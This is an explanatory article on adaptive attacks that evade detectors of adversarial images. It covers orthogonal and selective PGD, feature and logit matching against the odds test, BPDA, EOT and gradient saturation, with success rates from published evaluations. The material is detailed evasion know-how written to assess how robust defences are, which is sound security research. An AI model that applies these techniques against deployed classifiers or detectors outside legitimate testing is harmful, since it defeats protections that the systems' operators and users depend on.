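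The dot product of d with b is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0. With a step size of 0.1, a step along −a lowers the classifier's loss by 0.1 but raises the detector's score by 0.08. A step along −d lowers the loss by only 0.036 but leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order, so any change comes from the score's curvature and becomes negligible as the step shrinks.

Orthogonal steps make more progress as a pair, even though each one gains less on its own target than a plain step does. When the attack turns to the detector, a plain step along −b lowers the detector's score by 0.1 but raises the classifier's loss by 0.08. After one plain step against each model, both quantities are only 0.02 lower. The orthogonal direction for the detector is (0, 0.6), and one orthogonal step against each model lowers both quantities by 0.036. In this example, both pairs of steps move the image in the same direction,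 but the orthogonal pair moves it further. This fits Carlini's 2020 remark that alternating and orthogonal updates are equivalent given enough steps, but that orthogonal updates are more efficient when steps are limited.

Bryniarski and colleagues print the direction for a classifier step as ∇L minus "proj" of ∇g, with ∇L as the subscript. By the usual convention, this means subtracting the projection of ∇g onto ∇L, which is (−0.8, 0) in the example, to get (1.8, 0). That is a longer version of the plain step, so it would raise the detector's score more than the plain step does. But they state that the result is orthogonal to ∇g, so they clearly intended the formula for d above.

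Carlini's earlier version has a different flaw. It divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths instead of by b · b, and the two are equal only when the gradients have the same length. If the detector's gradient were twice as long, (−1.6, 1.2), the correct formula would still give (0.36, 0.48), but Carlini's earlier version would give (−0.28, 0.96). A step in that direction moves the classifier's loss the wrong way.

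The guarantee also fails in some implementations of PGD. If the attacker keeps only the signs of d, as standard L∞ attacks do, (0.36, 0.48) becomes (1, 1), and a descent step of 0.1 raises the detector's score by 0.02. Clipping to the budget can change the direction in the same way. When the two gradients are almost exactly opposed, the projection removes nearly all of a, so progress is slow in the very case the method was meant to handle.

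### Four detectors defeated

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on the honeypot detector and three others.

Dense layer analysis, by Philip Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones using the activations of the classifier's dense layers. In a dense layer, every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer.

The sensitivity inconsistency detector, by Jinyu Tian and colleagues, relies on the idea that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the classifier's decision boundary. It runs each image through the classifier and through a twin with an added wavelet layer, which shifts the boundary slightly. The two networks should give similar outputs for a clean image but different outputs for an adversarial one.

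Jiayang Liu and colleagues adapted their detector from steganalysis. Its features, called SPAM, record the differences between neighbouring pixels in eight directions and how often one difference follows another. Adversarial changes disturb these patterns. The detector works on ImageNet's larger images because small images contain too few pixel pairs for reliable statistics. The other three attacks used CIFAR-10.

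The table gives success rates for targeted attacks with random targets at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5/255). The original claims are the attack success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues attribute to the defence papers.

| Detector | Original claim | Selective, SR@5 | Orthogonal, SR@5 | Selective, SR@50 | Orthogonal, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
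| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis features | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

With a budget of 8/255, every attack tested reached an SR@5 of at least 99.6%. The SR@50 results for honeypots are even more damaging, because 93% of the orthogonal attacks produced images that the detector scored as cleaner than the median clean image. The defenders confirmed that the adversarial images got past the honeypot and dense layer detectors, so a programming error by the attackers is unlikely.

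In their steganalysis detector, Liu and colleagues classified the SPAM features with an ensemble of simple linear classifiers, which provides no useful gradients. Bryniarski and colleagues instead trained a three-layer network on the same features and replaced the step that rounds and counts pixel differences with a differentiable approximation. The 98.8% therefore shows that an attacker can make the features look clean to one network trained on them. It is weaker evidence against the published detector, whose classifier could separate the same features differently. The paper mentions using the network's gradients to attack the original detector, but gives no separate success rate for that attack. Bryniarski and colleagues also left out a second, richer set of features that Liu and colleagues had proposed, arguing that it followed the same principle and added little.

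It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new steps, because the defenders had produced the original figures with their own attacks, and Bryniarski and colleagues did not report results for a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same four detectors. Carlini's 2020 attack on the early honeypot detector allows a comparison. The tuned weighted sum lowered the AUC to 0.46, from a claimed minimum of 0.97 across earlier attacks. Alternating between the conditions, with orthogonal steps for the classifier, lowered it to 0.02. Careful tuning was thus enough to make the detector useless, and the new steps made almost every adversarial image score lower than the clean ones. Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and more layers. The honeypot detector that Bryniarski and colleagues defeated a year later also ignored a random sample of neurons.

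Which attack works better depends on the detector. The orthogonal version did better against honeypots and sensitivity inconsistency, especially at the stricter threshold, but the selective version succeeded more than twice as often against dense layer analysis. An evaluator who runs only one of them may badly overestimate a detector's robustness.

### How newer detectors have fared

The choice of attack also affects how strong a detector looks in later comparisons. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) and the paper by Yun and colleagues both list dense layer analysis with a robust accuracy of 62.6% at ε = 0.01 in their main results for adaptive attacks. Robust accuracy here is the share of images on which the attack fails, so this figure matches the orthogonal attack's 37.4% success rate. The selective attack, which He, Yang and colleagues cover separately in an appendix,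 reduced robust accuracy to only 17% in the 2021 tests.

He, Yang and colleagues' detector, BEYOND, compares an image with 50 altered copies of itself. It rejects the image if too few copies get the same label, or if their internal representations differ too much from the original's. They argue that an attacker needs large changes to carry the wrong label over to the copies but small changes to keep the representations close, so the two gradients cancel. At a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND's robust accuracy against Orthogonal PGD was 88.4% at ε = 0.01, but only 13.8% at ε = 8/255. Cancelling gradients make a summed loss hard to optimise but don't rule out adversarial images, and at the larger budget the attack usually found them.

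Detectors can also be trained against these attacks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, first trained detectors on ordinary PGD images. These detectors had a perfect AUC against PGD, yet Orthogonal and Selective PGD evaded them in 84% to 99% of attempts on average, depending on the dataset. After further training on fresh Orthogonal PGD images, the average success rate fell to 2% or less, at a budget of 16/255.

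Two problems with the tests cast doubt on the size of the improvement. Lapid and colleagues tested the hardened detectors only with PGD, the attack used in training, and its close relative. Their version of Selective PGD also adds the two losses whenever neither condition holds, which brings back the weighted sum for those steps. More seriously, the attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, with success rates of up to 17% across the budgets tested. Every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so a competent attack should succeed at least as often with a larger budget. The falling success rate suggests that the attacks failed to find adversarial images that existed within the large budgets.

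In Yun and colleagues' tests, attacking with a weighted sum worked better than Orthogonal PGD. Their full detector combines the reconstruction score with a measure of how much the classifier's output changes when the image is slightly transformed. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, its robust accuracy was 33.7% under Orthogonal PGD and between 20.7% and 23.4% under a weighted sum, depending on λ. The comparison is not exact, because the orthogonal attack followed a protocol from earlier papers while the weighted sum had its own settings, but it shows that Orthogonal PGD does not make the older weighted-sum method obsolete.

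The weighted sum could probably have done better still with a larger λ. Yun and colleagues tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but nothing higher. At a 50% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.0% and then 68.5% as λ rose. At a 5% rate it also fell, but by no more than the variation between runs. Carlini had kept raising λ on the honeypot detector until the attack got worse, which is necessary to confirm that the best value lies within the tested range.

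### Other ways to balance two goals

Attackers can also keep a weighted sum and adjust the weight automatically. *Augmented Lagrangian* methods, from general optimisation theory, solve a series of approximate problems and update the weight after each one, raising it while a condition is unmet and lowering it once the condition holds with a margin. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adapts this to adversarial examples. In principle, a detector's condition could have its own automatically adjusted weight, which would address the problem that the weight has to change during the search.

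Multi-objective optimisation instead recalculates the weights at every step. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) builds on a method that uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. This gives a step that improves every goal whenever such a step exists. In the two-pixel example, the shortest average is the midpoint of a and b, (0.1, 0.3). A descent step of size 0.1 along it lowers both the classifier's loss and the detector's score by 0.01.

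The method stops when it can't improve one goal without harming another, which can happen far from the result the attacker wants. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that it can settle at any such point, with no control over which, and that it often learns slowly. An attacker could end up with an image that the detector scores as very clean but the classifier still labels correctly, which is another case of perturbation waste. Selective PGD would continue from there, because it accepts a worse detector score in exchange for the wrong label.

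Practice in 2026 is mixed. *GraphRectify* and *USAD* rely on summed losses, while *GeoDetect* (2026), which presents a detector for models that link images with text, includes a selective attack among its adaptive tests. Bryniarski and colleagues advised against applying their method blindly, because it is only one way to avoid perturbation waste and may not suit every detector.

All of these attacks need a usable gradient from the detector's score. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* describes a more general attack that makes adversarial images follow the same distribution as clean ones in every layer of the classifier at once. The attack worked against four detectors that judge single images, and against others that look for unfamiliar or shifted data.

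## Copying the internal features of a clean image

An attacker can sometimes evade a detector without using its gradients. A classifier computes its label from the outputs of its hidden layers, called features, and many detectors use the same features. If an attacker can alter a picture of a dog until its features match those of a clean picture of a cat, the classifier will label it "cat" and the detector will give it the same score as the cat picture. This attack is known as feature matching, or logit matching when the features are the logits.

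### A source and a guide

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the method. They start from a source image x_s, which the attacker alters, and a guide image x_g, a clean image of another class. With φ(x) for the output of the chosen layer, the attack solves

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ < δ

The expression can meet both of the attacker's conditions even though it contains no label, detector score or weight λ. The label is h(φ(x)), where h is the classifier's remaining layers, and the detector's score is D(φ(x)). If φ(x′) equals φ(x_g), then h and D each receive the same input for both images and must return the same output. This holds for any D and any threshold, even if D has no gradient or the attacker has never seen it. The attacker only has to know which layer the detector reads and pick a guide that the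 detector accepts, and the detector accepts nearly all clean images.

However, the attacker does not need an exact match, because a detector accepts a wide range of features. Feature matching aims at a single point in that range, so it may need a larger perturbation than an attack that stops as soon as the detector accepts the image.

Sabour and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs so that a source image's 4,096 values in a late layer of the network CaffeNet came close to those of a guide image. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 levels in 255. Over 100 random pairs, the altered image never kept the source's label and took the guide's label 95% of the time. In that layer, the altered image's distance from the guide was on average 12% of the source's distance from the guide. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours there. A density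 detector like the one by Feinman and colleagues relies on such neighbours, so it would have little evidence that the image had been altered.

### The odds test

The best-known target of this attack is the detector in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019). It uses only the logits, repeatedly adding random noise to an image and measuring how they move. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had found that an adversarial image lies far closer to its own original than to any other image. For PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the distance to the original was only about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. They also found that the original class tends to surround the adversarial image on most sides. Noise should therefore push the logits back towards the true class, whereas the logits of a clean image should move only slightly and in no particular direction.

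Let y be the predicted class, i any other class and η the random noise. The detector estimates

S_i = E[ Z_i(x + η) − Z_y(x + η) ] − [ Z_i(x) − Z_y(x) ]

where E is the average over many draws of η. This is how much class i gains on the predicted class when noise is added. The detector rescales S_i by its usual mean and spread on clean images, and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any class i.

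Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two terms, S_i = s₁ + s₂:

s₁ = E[ Z_i(x + η) − Z_y(x + η) ]

s₂ = Z_y(x) − Z_i(x)

The first term measures sensitivity to noise and is large when noisy copies of the image tend to fall into class i. The second term measures confidence as the predicted class's lead over class i before any noise is added. An image passes only if the sum of the two terms is small.

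The standard attacks fail in the following example, which uses invented numbers and a threshold of 2. A clean image has a lead of 6 without noise and 5 on average with it, so s₂ = 6, s₁ = −5 and their sum is 1, which is below the threshold. A PGD image might have a lead of 25 that drops to 15 under noise. Noise doesn't change its label, but the sum is 10, so the detector rejects it. An image from an attack that seeks the smallest change might have a lead of only 0.1, and noise might then put class i ahead by 4. The detector rejects this image too, because the sum is 4.1.

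PGD fails on the confidence term because it keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, well after the label has changed. This fits Roth and colleagues' measurements, in which PGD images lay at an average L2 distance of 0.37 from the nearest class boundary, compared with 0.27 for clean images. Carlini and Wagner's attack fails on the noise term because, in its usual form, it stops just past the boundary, where s₂ is close to zero but a little noise is enough to change the label.

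The detector did very well against static attacks. With a large network on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of PGD images and rejected 0.2% of clean ones. With a smaller network, it caught 91.6% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack and rejected 4.8% of clean ones.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and combined PGD with EOT, averaging the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of the resulting images at a 4.5% false positive rate, and the researchers concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade it. But averaging over noise only makes the wrong label more stable, which lowers s₁, and the loss does not limit s₂. For example, an image with a lead of 40 without noise and 30 with it has a very stable label, but its sum is still 10.

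### Logit matching against the odds test

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the loss with ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖², where x_t is a clean image of another class, chosen for each image. They minimised it with PGD, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Every attack fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images.

The detector probably caught some of the altered images because they were still too sensitive to noise. An exact match would give x′ the same confidence term as the clean image, but the detector also uses the logits of noisy copies, and matching the logits at one point does not ensure that they match at nearby points.

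Roth and colleagues had also proposed a version with ten sources of noise, Gaussian and uniform, at different strengths. It needs thousands of classifications per image, and it caught even fewer of the attacks, 10%. The detector rejects an image that fails any one test, so false alarms accumulate unless the designer makes every test more lenient. An adversarial image that narrowly failed the single test can then pass the more lenient version. The other nine tests make up for this only if they catch enough of the images that the first one misses, and here they did not. Making the tests more lenient means raising their thresholds, since the detector rejects high values, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the defender has to lower them.

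The final attack also matched the target logits on noisy copies of the image, and detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate on clean images. If the logits equal those of x_t both with and without noise, s₁ and s₂ cancel and the statistic is zero. For a clean image, the statistic is usually slightly above zero because noise makes the classifier a little less certain. Adversarial images can therefore score lower than clean ones. Roth and colleagues' informed attacker had also averaged over noise, so the improvement came from the loss.

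Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a similar attack, which they call logit mimicry. For each class, they average the logits of its clean images and, separately, the logits of noisy copies of those images. They then pull the adversarial image towards both averages, instead of copying one clean image. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate and a moderate noise level, the odds test detected 99.9% of static attacks, 48.8% of attacks averaged over noise and 2.2% of mimicry attacks.

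They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that reads an image's ten logits together with the ten average logits of its noisy copies. Trained on static attacks, it caught 100% of static attacks, 93.5% of attacks averaged over noise and 1.6% of mimicry attacks. Averaging over noise had halved the detection rate of the simple test, but it evidently left other traces in the logits that the network could find, and mimicry removed nearly all of these.

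### Retraining the detector

A defender can respond by training the detector on the new attack. Hosseini and colleagues did this, then attacked the retrained detector with a loss that combines mimicry with the detector's output. They then repeated the exchange 25 times, each time making 1,000 adversarial images against the current detector and training it further on these and 1,000 clean images. The table gives the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate.

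| Detector's training | Against mimicry | Against a new attack on this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Static attacks only | 1.6% | not run |
| Mimicry attacks | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of new attacks | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Each stage of training made the detector better at catching mimicry, but a new attack defeated it every time. After 25 rounds, it rejected a smaller share of the new adversarial images than of clean ones. Hosseini and colleagues give no figures for the rounds in between, so it is unclear whether the final 2.9% was still rising.

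The 62.7% also shows that the mimicry images were imperfect copies. All those with the same target label were made to match one average set of logits, whereas the logits of real images scatter around that average. A trained detector may have learned to reject logits that lie too close to it. Copying the internal features of a single real image, as Tramèr and colleagues did, avoids this flaw.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiment alone is too narrow to support this, since it covers one small detector and one classifier without adversarial training. The matching argument is more general, because a detector must give the same output for identical logits, however it is retrained. But the argument applies only when the attacker can closely match a clean image's logits within the perturbation budget.

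### A generative classifier with a divergence test

Feature matching is also useful against defences that are too complicated to attack as a whole. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a 2019 defence by Yingzhen Li and colleagues, which classifies an image by estimating how well each class could have generated it. For every class, an encoder samples ten random codes, and two decoders turn each code back into an image and a label. The class's logit combines four measures of how well each code fits. A detector then compares the resulting probabilities with the average probabilities for training images of the predicted class. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and rejects the image if the gap is large.

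The standard attacks in the original paper did not reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero, even with a budget of 25/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms, the cross-entropy of the decoded label, varied much between classes. PGD on that term alone, averaged over more random codes, brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ordinary budgets. The detector caught 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

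To evade the detector completely, the attackers first tried to minimise the divergence directly, but this was slow and did not work. Matching the decoded logits to those of a clean image from another class worked 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the defence first passes the image through part of VGG, an ordinary pretrained network. Matching the VGG features of a clean image was easier and succeeded every time. The rest of the defence, including the encoder, random codes, four terms and divergence test, comes after these features, so the attackers did not need to differentiate any of it. The randomness makes no difference either, because identical features lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

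On MNIST, where the model has no VGG stage, each adversarial image had about a 90% chance of succeeding. The classifier's random codes may explain the failures, since they also make it mislabel an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, a simple PGD attack that stopped once it had fooled both the classifier and the detector succeeded on every image.

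### Noise tests since 2025

Researchers still propose detectors that rely on noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the idea to chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Their detector adds Gaussian noise to a scan and rejects the scan if the classifier's output, a single probability of disease, changes too much. On average it caught 94.8% of adversarial scans from four standard attacks and wrongly rejected 3.0% of clean ones. They argue that an adaptive attack is impossible to craft because noise destroys the adversarial change.

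Their experiments do not support this, because none of the four attacks were designed to account for the noise. The attacks also stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image near the boundary, where noise has the greatest effect. Running the attacks for longer might be enough to evade this detector, because it measures changes in a probability, which hardly moves once the classifier is confident. If noise lowers the logit from 10 to 5, the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993. The odds test would detect that drop of 5 because it measures the logits directly.

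The effect of noise also varies between kinds of model. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which describes a defence for models that link images with text, cites an earlier finding that adversarial images for such models are unusually stable under small noise, of 1/255 or 4/255, and become unstable only under larger disturbances. Its own test therefore compares the effects of noise at 4/255 and 32/255. A detector designed to identify adversarial images by their fragility would use the wrong signal at the smaller noise levels.

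### Where matching breaks down

If two images match at one layer of a network, they also match at every later layer, but they can still differ at earlier ones. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from CaffeNet's hidden layers, the early layers still resembled the source even though the late ones resembled the guide. This difference could help a detector that compares layers, like the one by Yun and colleagues, which reconstructs the inner layers from the last one. If the attacker copies only the last layer, the reconstruction should resemble the guide while the real inner layers still resemble the source, and the mismatch should raise the detector's score.

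An attacker can respond by matching the earliest layer that the detector reads, but this is much harder. With a limit of 10 levels, Sabour and colleagues could reduce the distance to the guide to 12% at the late layer, but only to 66% at CaffeNet's second convolutional layer. Raising the limit to 25 levels reduced the distance at that earlier layer to 45%. If the detector reads the pixels themselves, the only exact match is the guide image, which is far outside the limit.

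*FeatureLens* (2025) is a detector of this kind. It feeds statistics of the image to simple classifiers and does not use the features of the model under attack, so matching those features gives the attacker no control over its score. However, the source image is clean, so the attacker can try to match its pixel statistics while matching the classifier's features to those of the guide. The attacker then has to balance two separate goals again. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the steganalysis detector shows that an attacker can at least approximate such statistics with a differentiable function.

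Matching can also fail because, for some images or networks, no small change reproduces the guide's internal features. On some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes large enough to make traces of the guide visible. The later attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at 8/255, so this was not a general obstacle for that dataset.

Robustly trained classifiers are a more serious obstacle. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that their features correspond to things a person can recognise in the image. Copying another image's features should then require visible changes. Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to fail against the odds test if the defender used such a classifier, but left open how well the combination would work. The detector would still have attacks to catch, because an attacker can often change the label without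 matching the features. In Roth and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 55.2%. If feature matching fails, Tramèr and colleagues suggest adding the confidence term s₂ directly to the loss.

An attacker may also succeed with a looser match. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) pulled an image's features towards the region of clean images of its class instead of towards one particular image. This was meant to evade a detector that rejects images whose features lie far from that region, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A small penalty on this distance cut detection on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0%. The images also evaded a second detector that Borji had fitted on separate data, and the method worked against an adversarially trained network. Unlike an ordinary adversarial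 attack, however, this one changes an image so heavily that people can no longer recognise it, while the classifier keeps the correct label. It sets a minimum size for the change and no maximum, so it is weak evidence about what an attacker could do to a robust classifier with only small changes.

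## Why a detector's gradients can mislead, and how attackers recover them

Feature matching avoids the detector's gradients but still needs the classifier's, and most other adaptive attacks need both. A gradient is exact only for vanishingly small changes to the image. An attack takes larger steps, so it works only if the gradient stays roughly accurate over each step. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not point towards them.

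Suppose a detector's score depends on a single property u of the image and falls steadily from 0.9 at u = 0 to 0.1 at u = 8, and the detector rejects images that score above 0.5. An attacker starting at u = 0 can follow the slope past u = 4, where the detector accepts the image. If the designer rounds the score to 0 or 1, it becomes 1 up to u = 4 and 0 beyond it, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never changes the image. The detector still accepts the same images as before, including every adversarial example.

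*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits set by each defence's own paper. Some of the seven contained steps without a useful derivative, some were random, and some involved very long computations, and attackers need a different remedy for each of these problems.

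### Steps with no derivative

Many detectors contain operations whose output jumps between fixed values. A hard vote counts how many models raise an alarm, and the count stays the same until a model's output crosses its threshold. A nearest-neighbour detector may count how many of the closest training images share the predicted label. A decision tree compares a feature with a cut-off at each branch, and its output depends only on which side of each cut-off the feature falls. In each case, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere.

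Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by treating the two directions of the computation differently. The attack runs the real component forwards, so every score it sees is genuine. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the component with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a component q returns something close to its input, as image-cleaning steps usually do, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. For a later stage f, this gives

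∇ f(q(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at q(x)

For example, a detector might round each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before scoring the image, so 100 becomes 96. If the score falls by 0.02 for each level the rounded value rises, the true gradient at 100 is zero, but BPDA gives −0.02. The attack therefore raises the value 2 levels at a time, to 102, 104 and 106. At 106 the value rounds to 112, so the score has dropped by 0.32.

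Attackers can use different substitutes for other components, replacing a hard vote with the sum of the models' alarm probabilities, a count of neighbours with a sum of weights that decrease with distance, and each branch of a tree with a sigmoid. These substitutes give only approximate gradients, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attacker must still use the real component in the forward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another.

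One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The designers had built a special attack for this format, which left a normally trained CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. BPDA cut this to 0%. For level k, the substitute was max(x − k/10, 0), which has a slope of 1 once the value x passes the level. (The paper states that rounding this down gives back the real encoding, but it has to be rounding up, since 0.56 must become 1.)

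The designers also trained a version on examples from their special attack and reported 80% accuracy. Its accuracy against BPDA was 30%, well below the roughly 50% of an adversarially trained model without the encoding. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the examples it sees, so if masking weakens the attack used in training, the model never learns to resist strong attacks.

BPDA with the identity function also defeated JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, two image-cleaning steps that another of the nine papers had tested on ImageNet. Attackers needed no substitute function to evade a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed. The detector's designers had tried an adaptive attack that failed, but static adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence evaded the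 detector.

### Very long computations

A defence can have useless gradients even if every step is differentiable, because it may have too many steps. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so a hundred slopes of 0.5 give about 10^(−30), and a hundred slopes of 2 give about 10^(30). Defences that run an optimisation loop on each image have this problem, because the loop amounts to an extremely deep network.

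PixelDefend, another of the nine defences, uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced accuracy to 9% using BPDA, which skips the replacement step on the backward pass.

Another remedy is reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning loop would leave unchanged. The attacker can then search over z without differentiating through the loop. For Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce, this means searching among that network's own outputs. Adversarial digits existed there, but Defense-GAN's imperfect loop altered them. BPDA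 succeeded on only 45% of images, and Defense-GAN was the one defence of the seven that the attackers broke only partially.

### Randomness

If a detector adds fresh noise to every image or switches off random parts of a network, each backward pass gives a different gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over several draws:

∇ E[ L(x, r) ] ≈ ( ∇L(x, r₁) + … + ∇L(x, r_n) ) / n

where r₁ to r_n are independent draws of the defence's randomness.

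The number of draws matters because PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.01 and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. One draw has the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and raises this to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%.

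Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that drops random units in every layer, had been tested by its designers with a single gradient step. Attackers who averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of about 4/255 and to 0% at 8/255. A second defence resized each ImageNet photograph by a random amount and added random padding. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which produced images fitted only to those patterns, and wrote that an attack on many more would be "computationally impossible". Attackers who sampled from the full range reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

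Restarting an attack many times does not replace averaging the gradients at each step, because every attempt still follows noisy gradients. ME-Net, a 2019 defence, deletes random pixels and fills in the image by a method that has no useful derivative. The original evaluation used BPDA with repeated restarts. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack, which reduced accuracy to 35% for the normally trained model and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Averaging each step over 40 random deletions lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives over 40%, so adding the defence had again made adversarial training less effective.

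The remaining 15% was probably genuine robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the random stage and attacked the normally trained network directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. They also found that the filled-in images looked much like the ones with missing pixels, so the identity function was a poor substitute for the whole process. But when they applied BPDA only to the filling-in stage, where the approximation was better, the attack became slightly weaker.

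Averaging gives a reliable gradient of the attacker's chosen loss, but that loss may still be the wrong one to optimize. The odds test, for example, largely withstood averaging until the attackers switched to a logit-matching loss.

### Saturated outputs

An ordinary classifier can also have a zero gradient because it is very confident. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is that class's predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. If the correct class has a logit of 0 and the only other class has a logit of −200, the other class's probability is about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). The 32-bit numbers that most neural networks use cannot represent a positive value below about 10^(−45), so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the correct class's as exactly 1. Both derivatives are then exactly zero, so backpropagation gives a zero gradient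 for every pixel.

A tiny gradient stops a PGD attack under an L∞ limit only if floating-point arithmetic rounds it to zero, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A detector's output can saturate in the same way. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of a logit D equals exactly 1 once D is above about 17, so an attack that tries to lower the probability gets a zero gradient, while one that lowers D itself still gets an ordinary gradient.

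The Max-Mahalanobis classifier of 2020 has a fixed centre for each class in feature space and is trained to place images near the right one. The logit for a class is minus the distance to its centre. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200. Standard attacks had reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%, and dividing all the logits by a large constant before attacking reduced it to 18%. The division cannot change which logit is largest, so the earlier attacks had partly failed for numerical reasons. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's centre in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5% with perturbations of about 8/255.

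A model's gradients can mislead even when nobody designed it as a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One was a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, trained only on clearly empty and clearly filled bubbles. Its gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

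They traced one such failure by hand, on an artificial pencil mark for which the network's logits were 49.2 and −48.6. They attribute the zero to underflow in 32-bit arithmetic, but the smaller probability, about 3 × 10^(−43), is just large enough for the format to represent at reduced precision. Software and graphics processors often replace such numbers with zero to save time, which may be what happened here. If the logits differed by 200, the smaller probability would be too small for the format to represent at all.

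The remedy was to replace cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, which has a useful gradient however far apart the logits are. The table gives the ResNet-20's accuracy under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second training set adds over 400,000 artificial marks that are hard to classify.

| Training set | Attack loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
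| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| With difficult marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With difficult marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first network was robust to small changes, and gradient masking exaggerated its robustness only at perturbation budgets large enough for people to see the changes. The second network failed completely at the smallest budget, but cross-entropy hid this failure. A zero gradient therefore does not show whether a model is robust.

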